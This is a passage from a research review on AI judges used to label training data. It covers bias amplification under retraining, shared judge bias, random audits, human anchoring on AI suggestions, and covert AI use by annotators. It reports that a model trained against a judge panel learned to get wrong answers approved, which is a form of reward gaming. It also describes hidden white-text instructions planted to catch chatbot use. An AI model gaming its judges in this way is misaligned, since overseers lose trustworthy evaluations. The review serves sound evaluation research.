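Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether a trait grows stronger when each model trains on text from the one before. "Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further. They started with small open models given one of seven traits, such as flattery, superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity, and used GPT-4o-mini to score the trait's strength from 1 to 100.

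When each new model started from the same initial model and imitated its predecessor's text, traits mostly persisted or faded. Only 12 of 270 runs with free-form documents showed growth, defined as a rise of at least 15 points. Growth was also easily disrupted when models learned from chat answers. In one case, adding two examples to the original 24 made the trait fade instead of grow.

Preference training gave a different result. In each round of DPO, the preferred answer came from the newest model and the rejected one from the initial model. Traits grew under a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme, when training continued from the newest model, but mostly did not grow when every round restarted from the initial model. The only restarted configuration in which a trait grew used a large dataset and a constant learning rate, and the growth stopped after the second round.

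Suppose one round of training makes a chatbot's answers three points warmer on some scale. Five rounds that each build on the last could make them 15 points warmer. If each round restarts from the original model instead, the answers would end up about three points warmer, as long as the labels do not change.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about AI judges because it did not include one. The newest model's answer won every comparison by design. A judge that chose its own family's answers a few percentage points too often would have a much weaker effect, and some of its choices would be right. Still, the result shows that how a developer retrains a model can matter as much as the labels.

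### When human choices backfire

People's choices might move the models back towards human preferences. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) cites earlier work by Ferbach and colleagues that supports this for a single model that trains on its own output. If people select the outputs they like in every round, the model moves towards their preferences.

Zhang and colleagues found that adding user-selected data can move a model away from its own users' taste when two models train on each other's output. In one experiment, one image generator had simulated users who preferred warm colors, and the other had simulated users who preferred cool ones. The team increased the share of user-selected images in the first model's training data from 50% to 60%. This brought the model closer to its own users' taste when no more than 30% of its AI-generated training images came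 from the other model. When that share was much larger, the same increase moved it further away, because many of the added images reflected the other group's taste.

The team used a formula for color in place of real users and made the simulated users' tastes conflict, so the experiment shows only that more human selection can backfire. For data labeling, it suggests that a developer should not treat all "human-selected" data as a correction, because chatbot answers selected by another company's users may bring that company's standard into the training data.

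### Why asking again may not help

A developer who doubts a label might have another AI judge check it. The proof in *JABER* that such checks can raise confidence in a wrong label without limit depends on how strongly the judges share a bias. Yang and colleagues use w for how strongly a check responds to whether the label is right, and d for how strongly the shared bias pushes it to approve:

probability of approving a right label = 1 / (1 + e^−(d + w))

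probability of approving a wrong label = 1 / (1 + e^−(d − w))

Without bias, d is zero. If w is 1.39, the check then approves 80% of right labels and 20% of wrong ones, so each approval multiplies the odds that the label is right by four and each rejection divides them by four. But if d is twice w, the check approves a wrong label 80% of the time. Ten checks of that label will typically give eight approvals and two rejections, and a system that ignores the bias will multiply the odds by 4⁶, or 4,096. If it started at 50%, it now assigns the wrong label a 99.98% probability of being right. This probability keeps rising with more checks whenever d is larger than w, because the check approves the wrong label more often than it rejects it.

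A system that allows for the bias avoids this false certainty but may never find out whether the label is right. Suppose it starts with a 70% chance that the label is right and, independently, a 30% chance that the bias is present. After many checks with about 80% approvals, two explanations remain: a right label without bias (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) and a wrong label with bias (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09). Both predict the same approval rate, so further checks cannot distinguish between them. The system's confidence that the label is right settles at 0.49 / 0.58, or about 84%.

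A fresh label can help if the bias affects it differently. Suppose a new labeler without the bias is right 80% of the time, judges the pair without seeing the old label, and disagrees with it. Disagreement is four times as likely when the old label is wrong as when it is right, so confidence in the old label falls from 84% to about 58%. Fresh labels of this kind help on average, but any particular one may be wrong.

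Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a claim that *The Hobbit* was not published on September 21, 1937. The book was published that day, so the original label, "refuted", was correct. But the team had given the AI judges a background text with the wrong date, September 22. A check rejected the correct label, and a second model replaced it with a wrong one because it had read the same text. The system estimated only a 76% chance that the new label was right, so it sent the claim to a third model, which had not seen the text and looked up the date itself. That model restored the correct label.

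On the 40 claims in this test, the full method made no errors and a version that ignored shared bias made one, so the practical benefit of accounting for shared bias is uncertain. There is clearer evidence that another check can add little: on the adversarial items in LLMBar, a test of AI judges, follow-up judgments supported right and wrong choices at nearly the same rate (68.8% and 68.5%).

Zhou's experiments suggest that a developer can get a fresh judgment from the same model by changing the question. Qwen3 4B approved 71.9% of wrong answers when the prompt told it to recompute the solution and verify the answer shown, but 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer first, with the other still visible. The method requires a problem with a checkable answer and a judge that can solve it. On programming problems, committing to an answer first made a weaker judge slightly worse. A judge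 asked which of two answers is more tactful may apply the same preferences again, even if it commits to an answer first.

### Which steps researchers have measured

| Step in the loop | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| AI judges favor text like their own | Measured, with large differences between judges |
| They are more confident about such text, so the router keeps it | Mostly inferred |
| Training moves answers towards what the judge approves | Measured on mathematics problems |
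| The next judge learns the bias | Measured for simpler classifiers, inferred for AI judges |
| Checks on routed items miss confident errors | Follows from how routing works |
| The bias grows over repeated routing and retraining | No study of the whole loop appears to exist |

The second step is plausible because AI judges tend to favor text that is predictable to them. But a judge may still have low confidence in its verdict when both answers are predictable.

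*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a dataset of 400,000 labeled documents, supports the fourth step. Many labels were wrong in the same direction because nobody had specified the boundaries between categories. A model trained on the labels confidently repeated the mistakes, so a program that looks for labels the model rates as unlikely could not measure the error rate. In the TikTok study, the classifiers trained on AI labels also made more of their errors with high confidence.

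The loop is a reasonable concern because evidence supports several of its steps separately, but the size of its effect is unknown. One weak step could stop it, for example if the judge is unsure about most of the pairs on which its bias matters. The case for guarding against it is stronger in the kind of system that Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) envisage in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, where people only start the process and the model then selects its data, trains and evaluates itself.

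### Random audits over time

Random audits are the most dependable safeguard because they can find errors without relying on the judge's confidence. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) combines them with routing. People check every item below a confidence threshold and a small random share of those above it. The system adjusts the threshold after each error so that the share of the AI's errors that nobody checks approaches a chosen target.

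With a target of 10% and spot checks on 2% of the confident items, an error in a spot check raises the threshold 440 times as much as an error below the threshold lowers it. This is because each error found in a spot check represents about 50 errors among the confident items, most of which nobody saw. The method does not require calibrated confidence, and its guarantee holds even if the AI changes in response to earlier audits, as it would with retraining. The guarantee assumes that the human auditor is always right, and it is weak until the AI has made many errors.

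A guarantee can also require a lot of human labeling. In the worked example, suppose the judge was also wrong on 800 of the 2,000 pairs sent to people, for a total of 1,100 errors. The 300 confident errors, which went unchecked, are 27% of that total. To reduce the unchecked share to 10%, people would have to find about 190 of the 300. If the errors are spread evenly over the judge's confidence scores, that would mean labeling around 5,000 of the 8,000 kept pairs. If the audit shows that the errors involve the judge's own style, people could catch all 300 by labeling only the 1,000 pairs where that style appears.

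Estimates from a random audit stay valid even if the judges share a bias. In simulations in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026), the estimates stayed valid when the correlation between the judges' errors rose from about 0.16 to 0.82.

The developer has to keep the random sample separate from items that people check because the AI was unsure. In *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026), people checked a random sample of 293 records and all 35 records with a low-confidence label, including ten already in the sample. They removed 31 of the 38 low-confidence labels, so those checks were useful for finding errors. But only the random sample could show how reliable the labels were on the 849 records that nobody checked.

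Auditors should also judge the items without seeing the AI's label, as they did in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026), a study of a cybersecurity benchmark. Two rounds of AI review had agreed on 1,400 tasks. People reviewed 90 of them blind and changed two labels, which suggests about 12 errors in total. Both errors were in one category, but the other categories may also contain errors, since the sample from each was small.

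A single audit cannot show whether a bias is growing. The developer needs people to label a new random sample after each round of retraining, because the old human labels don't cover the new model's answers. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a deployed system that works this way. A person and the judge label each sampled conversation independently, and a second reviewer settles disagreements. The team uses the results to update the reference labels it tests both its judges and its human raters against.

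### Unrelated judges, restarts and records

Judges from different companies are only partly independent, and Zhou's results show that they can become even less so when a panel of them supplies the training signal. When Qwen was trained to satisfy judges from three model families at once, the share of its wrong answers that all three approved rose from 41% to 73%. A larger Qwen judge not used in the training approved 85%, up from 56%. An AI judge kept out of training therefore can't replace human labels or, where possible, a program that checks the answers.

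Restarting from an earlier model is worthwhile when a developer trains repeatedly on preferences, because it consistently limited the growth of bias in Roe and colleagues' experiments. But it protects only against bias stored in the model. The bias returns if the restarted chatbot trains on all the old labels or if the same judge labels its answers. Restarting the judge as well would help only if its starting version lacked the bias.

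Records of who gave each label make such a clean start possible. For each preference pair, the developer can store whether a person or a model gave the label, the model's version, the prompt, the confidence score, and whether the pair was part of a random audit. If an audit shows that one version of the judge favored its own style, the developer can find and replace that version's labels. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) also stores how each label follows from written rules and the qualities assigned to the answers. Such a record can show whether a mistake came from a rule or from the judge's reading of an answer.

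In the worked example, a developer without records could not tell the 300 wrong labels from the rest and might have to relabel all 10,000. Records also prevent people from later mistaking AI labels for human ones, which matters because the next audit must check the judge against labels it did not produce.

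## Does a person who works alongside AI still judge independently?

A random audit exposes an AI judge's errors only if the auditors reach their own verdicts. In an earlier example, an AI judge accepted three percentage points more answers than people did, so the developer corrected the acceptance rate from 84% to 81%. Suppose the auditors see the judge's verdict first and adopt it in two thirds of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed. The measured difference would shrink from three points to one, and the developer would correct the rate only to 83%. That rate would also look more precise, because the human and AI labels would differ less.

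Human labels can become copies of the AI's in several ways. An annotator who reads "the AI prefers answer A" before reading the answers may start from that verdict and look for reasons to keep it. Psychologists call this anchoring, and it can affect even people who are trying hard. An annotator in a hurry may rubber-stamp the verdict without checking it. An annotator who was supposed to work alone may paste both answers into a chatbot and submit its choice. Hiding the AI's verdict prevents anchoring and rubber-stamping, but it doesn't stop annotators from secretly using a chatbot.

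### What happens when people see the AI's labels first

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested anchoring with 410 crowd workers. In the main experiment, workers read 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination, and marked which of 20 themes each contained, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family. Five people labeled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some workers had no help. Others saw themes suggested by GPT-4, shown as a plain list, a list marked as coming from AI, or options already highlighted.

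| | No suggestions | Suggestions from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that the human majority also chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28% to 38% |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66 to 79 seconds |
| GPT-4's score against the majority's labels (F1) | 0.47 | 0.79 (plain list) |

Workers who saw suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they failed simple comprehension questions about as often as the others. They were no faster, although they spent part of their extra time rating the suggestions. In a very small test in *AnnoABSA* (2026), however, suggestions cut the time per item from 34.8 to 24.2 seconds.

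In the last row of the table, GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, and only the human labels had changed. A developer who had people review GPT-4's labels and then validated GPT-4 against the reviewed labels would have greatly overestimated how well it matched unaided people. The suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show. "Basing decisions on data" appeared as a motive for vaccination in 4 excerpts without suggestions and in 19 with them.

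The unaided labels were not necessarily better, since these workers often disagreed and may have missed themes that GPT-4 found. But when another group saw suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, its labels moved towards Llama's, raising Llama's score from 0.44 to 0.79. The two models scored only 0.62 against each other, so people seem to have largely followed whichever model they saw rather than all converging on the right labels. Both models are old, and following a more accurate one would do less harm.

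### Approving without checking

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how well people check suggestions when there is a right answer. Each of 2,784 crowd workers saw ten tables from company reports. Every table came with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and the worker decided whether the figure was correct. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves so they could plant particular errors.

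Workers caught 82% of the errors with wrong digits and about 77% of those with figures from a different year or emissions category. When spotting an error required understanding the rules for what counts, they caught only 31%. A program could find many of the wrong digits by searching the table for the number, so the workers did worst on the errors for which a developer most needs a person.

A bonus for accuracy did not help, though it was only £0.75 and only the top tenth of workers could earn it. Seeing three wrong suggestions at the start did not make people noticeably more careful. When workers had to enter the right figure each time they rejected a suggestion, they rejected fewer wrong suggestions and fewer correct ones, presumably because rejecting had become more work, so accuracy barely changed. People who had expressed distrust of AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors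 than people who liked it.

Everyone in the experiment worked with suggestions, so it does not show how many of the mistakes the suggestions caused. Some were probably due to the difficulty of the task. On one table, only 21% of workers accepted a correct suggestion that required specialist knowledge to confirm, so most workers were not approving every suggestion.

Comparisons with unaided people provide better evidence of harm. In Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, raters who saw the AI's verdicts did worse than unaided raters when those verdicts were wrong. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) cites a similar finding for AI labels. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that this bias appears to vary in strength with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

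### Persuaded, or willing to accept either answer?

When a person changes their label after seeing the AI's, the AI may have swayed them, or both labels may have been reasonable. For *DyMT-ESB*, a test of social bias in chatbots (Hida, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026), three of the researchers labeled 125 chatbot responses as biased or unbiased without seeing the labels from the AI judge, GPT-4o-mini. Their majority label matched the judge's on 79% of the responses.

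In a second phase, each annotator went back to the responses where they had disagreed with the judge, read its label and reasoning, and decided whether the label was acceptable. Counting accepted labels as agreement raised the match to 97%. The number of responses on which the majority disagreed with the judge fell from about 26 to about four.

The second phase could only raise agreement with the judge, because nobody reviewed the labels that already matched. "Acceptable" is also a weaker standard than "correct", since a person can accept a label they would not have chosen. Hida and colleagues present the second phase as a way to understand the disagreements and warn against treating its results as independent agreement.

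The result could mean that the annotators saw something they had missed when they read the judge's reasoning, that either label was reasonable for many of the responses, or that people abandoned a sound judgment because the explanation was fluent. To find out, a researcher could show some annotators the judge's label and others the opposite label, with equally well-written reasons for each. If people accept either label on the contested responses but reject wrong labels on clear ones, both labels are probably reasonable for the contested responses. If they also accept wrong labels on the clear ones, they are deferring to the AI.

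Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, come closer to separating these explanations. They asked 51 Hungarian high-school students whether each of 50 knee X-rays showed arthritis, once before and once after seeing a deliberately imperfect AI's answer. The students changed only 243 of their 2,550 answers (9.5%), and a third of their final answers still contradicted the AI. Committing to an answer first may have helped them resist the AI's influence, but the study had no comparison group that saw the AI's answer first.

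A panel of one radiologist and two trainees judged 23 of the 50 images too unclear to call. The students changed 12% of their answers on those images and 7% on the rest. Seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy by 7.7 points on the unclear images and 2.5 points on the others, measured against the labels in the public dataset the images came from. But the AI had learned from labels in the same dataset, so students who followed it on the unclear images were mostly adopting the dataset's convention, which was not clearly a better answer.

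This suggests that both explanations can be true at once, because people are easiest to sway when more than one answer is reasonable. However, the panel's verdicts are not firm, since its members agreed only weakly on whether the images showed arthritis before they discussed them (kappa 0.38).

### Recording the person's answer first

A developer can benefit from an AI's second look and still keep a person's own view by recording the person's view first. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), annotators mark the private details that two answers reveal, choose the better answer and explain their choice. They see an AI's comparison of what each answer contains only after that, and they may then revise their labels. The developer can store both versions, using the first to measure how closely an AI judge matches people and the second as the better-informed label.

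Some evidence suggests that people's judgments stay independent when they draft an answer before consulting AI. In a pilot for *SciPaths* (2026), annotators broke down scientific papers into the earlier contributions they depended on. Some drafted their own answer and then consulted an AI model. Pairs of annotators agreed on 69% to 78% of the contributions, with no clear difference between assisted and unassisted pairs, so the AI did not noticeably make their answers more alike. But only two people worked without AI, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

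Yi expects that showing a reviewer two conflicting AI readings of a historical document will also reduce anchoring, since neither is the default. This is plausible but untested, and the reviewer may still end up choosing between two wrong readings.

### Using AI in secret

In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used AI when asked to summarize texts. More recent figures vary widely by platform. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) recruited 250 people in July and August 2025 for a survey about drones and privacy, and recorded when they copied and pasted text. On the standard version of the survey, the researchers suspected 8% of participants on the platform Prolific of using AI to write answers, compared with 83.7% on Mechanical Turk.

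Both figures are approximate because the researchers could not confirm who had used AI, and 8% of the Prolific group was only four people. No Prolific participants admitted using AI when asked. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, a possible sign of coordinated accounts. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected AI use to at least 27.5%, but 29.4% of participants then gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

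These figures are for written survey answers, and there seems to be no equally recent estimate for labeling. The rate could be lower, because clicking a label takes less effort than writing a paragraph. It would also be harder to measure, because a worker who asks a chatbot which answer is better just clicks A or B, leaving no pasted text for researchers to detect.

Annotators sometimes use AI instead of judging independently. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) asked annotators to choose the better of two research plans, and the team caught one using an AI model during a pilot. It then added warnings and hidden instructions in white text, which a person would overlook but a chatbot would read if someone pasted in the whole page.

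Researchers often suspect AI use but have no reliable way to detect it. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written responses from crowd workers, 44 had seen responses they believed came from AI. Most of those 44 treated unusually fast completion as a sign of AI use, but the suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's study were, if anything, slower than the others. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

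Labelers who secretly use AI can distort a developer's validation of an AI judge in the same way that anchoring does. If some of the "human" labels come from the same model as the judge, agreement will be too high, and the developer will have no record that explains why.

### Unaided people make mistakes too

Keeping AI away from annotators does not guarantee good labels. Hartmann discarded the work of 23 of 41 crowd workers in the pronoun study, but not all of them had been careless. Hartmann first excluded everyone who did worse than chance on items that required looking up the surrounding discussion, then kept only the more accurate half of the rest. Judging from the numbers, about eight of the 48 crowd workers and students in this part of the study failed the first check, so most of the 23 were excluded for ranking in the lower half of those who passed.

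The discarded work was still useful when combined with the rest. The majority vote of all 48 people was right on 86.2% of the items, while the people Hartmann kept averaged 78.5% individually. Claims of expertise were less useful, since crowd workers who said they had expertise in the English language scored 68.5% and those who did not scored 69.0%.

Fatigue and routine can cause people to overlook things. For *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators marked what each of more than 10,000 short texts revealed about the speaker, such as their sex or whether they were vegetarian. An expert later relabeled a selection that focused on disagreements. For eight of the nine attributes, more than 90% of the annotators' labels were right, but the annotators had often missed about half of the cases. The AI had found some of those, including one in which an Italian speaker complained that a dish did not look vegetarian.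 The miss rate for the whole dataset was probably lower, because the expert concentrated on contested items.

Annotators may not have settled opinions on questions of value. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often answer without holding a view, or form one on the spot from cues in the question. In their analysis of two datasets, removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Many of the original labels therefore depended on who happened to be included. Some would have reversed by chance in any smaller group, so 18.6% is not an estimate of how many were wrong.

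A label alone also makes such problems hard to diagnose. Imamovic and colleagues struggled to assess their students' labels for sentences in TED talks because they could not tell which words the students had reacted to. They recommend having annotators mark the expression that led to each label.

### People decide what matters, AI looks for it

In Dietz (2026), *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, experts only choose the criteria, and an AI model checks every answer against them. Each criterion is a "nugget", one piece of information that a good answer should contain or avoid. The paper's example is a question about the effects of the global demand for avocados.

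1. The expert reads answers from several AI systems in random order, without the systems' names, and highlights important passages or writes notes. One note reads "rise in criminal activity due to avocado popularity".
2. The expert decides whether each nugget is something an answer must have, should have or should avoid.
3. An AI model turns the highlighted passage and the note into a question, in this case how rising demand has contributed to crime in Mexico. The expert can edit the wording, and the model may not add nuggets of its own.
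4. The expert checks which answers the AI would match to the nugget, with quotations and a grade from 1 to 5. If the wording is so narrow that nothing matches, or so broad that everything does, the expert changes it.
5. The AI checks every answer against every nugget, and a program combines the grades into scores, with more weight on essential nuggets and penalties for things to avoid.
6. The expert examines the resulting ranking, tries it with individual nuggets or different weights, and checks that low-ranked answers really lack useful information.

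For the deposit question, an expert might require that an answer explain how to ask for an itemized list, and might penalize any answer that gives one deadline as if it applied everywhere. Those two nuggets would be enough to rank answer A above answer B. The AI could then apply the same nuggets to the next thousand answers to that question.

Researchers have used nuggets to evaluate search and question-answering systems for more than two decades, but at first people did all the matching by hand, which made the method expensive. Dietz's version is a prototype. The paper reports no experiment on whether experts using it are less anchored, more consistent or faster, and it cites earlier work to support the AI's role in matching. The case for the design therefore rests on evidence that people follow AI labels they see first, and on the good results of AI judges with narrow, explicit criteria.

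The design also lets AI influence the evaluation in some ways. Experts read AI-written answers before they write any nuggets, so they may overlook an important point that the answers all omit. This risk would be lower if experts first listed some requirements from the question alone. In the last step, an expert who expects one system to win could adjust the weights until it does. The AI's matches can also be wrong, so people still need to check a random sample of them without seeing the AI's grades.

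Some criteria are also hard to express as pieces of information. An AI can easily check whether a response "mentions an itemized list", but to check whether it "has the right tone for a worried tenant", the AI has to decide what the right tone is. In *EUDAIMONIA*, AI judges did worst on flattery for a similar reason.

### Criteria drift

People often discover what they want by looking at outputs, so they can't always write the criteria once and leave the rest to AI. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* describes 2024 research by Shankar and colleagues, who called this "criteria drift". People refined their criteria as they graded, and some criteria depended on the outputs they saw, so nobody could have fully defined them in advance.

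Someone writing the deposit rubric may think to forbid advice to withhold the last month's rent only after seeing a chatbot give it. Adding that rule improves the rubric. Standards can also change for bad reasons. An annotator who has just read fifty terrible answers may start accepting mediocre ones, and *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) cites evidence that how common a category is in a sample can affect how readily people apply it.

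In that study, annotators marked uses of a rhetorical device that annoyed them. To measure drift, each annotator later relabeled 40 items from early in a batch, which were given new identifiers and mixed in with the rest, without seeing the first label. Suppose 12 of the 40 labels change. If six change in each direction, the annotator is probably just inconsistent. If 11 of the 12 change from "acceptable" to "annoying", the standard has almost certainly become stricter. The test cannot show which standard is better, so somebody still has to look at the items and decide.

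An AI labeler with a fixed rubric avoids this kind of drift, but it also keeps applying a rule after people would have seen that the rule was wrong. In the pronoun study, people's comments helped reveal the contradiction in the instructions. A person therefore has to keep reading outputs, especially when a new model produces kinds of answers that the rubric's author never saw.

Revising a codebook can also make earlier labels out of date. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* describes a process in which experts revise a codebook for several AI models, while the final dataset keeps labels that were already agreed. That saves work, but if a revision changes the meaning of a category, some of the retained labels may follow the old rule. AI labels are cheap to replace, but outdated human labels are a bigger problem when developers use them to check the AI. An AI that correctly applies the new codebook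 will seem to make mistakes when a developer scores it against labels based on the old one.

It is therefore cheaper to do most of the revising early, on a small pilot sample such as the one in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*. For medical texts at $42 per label, 50 pilot labels would cost $2,100, while redoing 500 reference labels after a late revision would cost $21,000.
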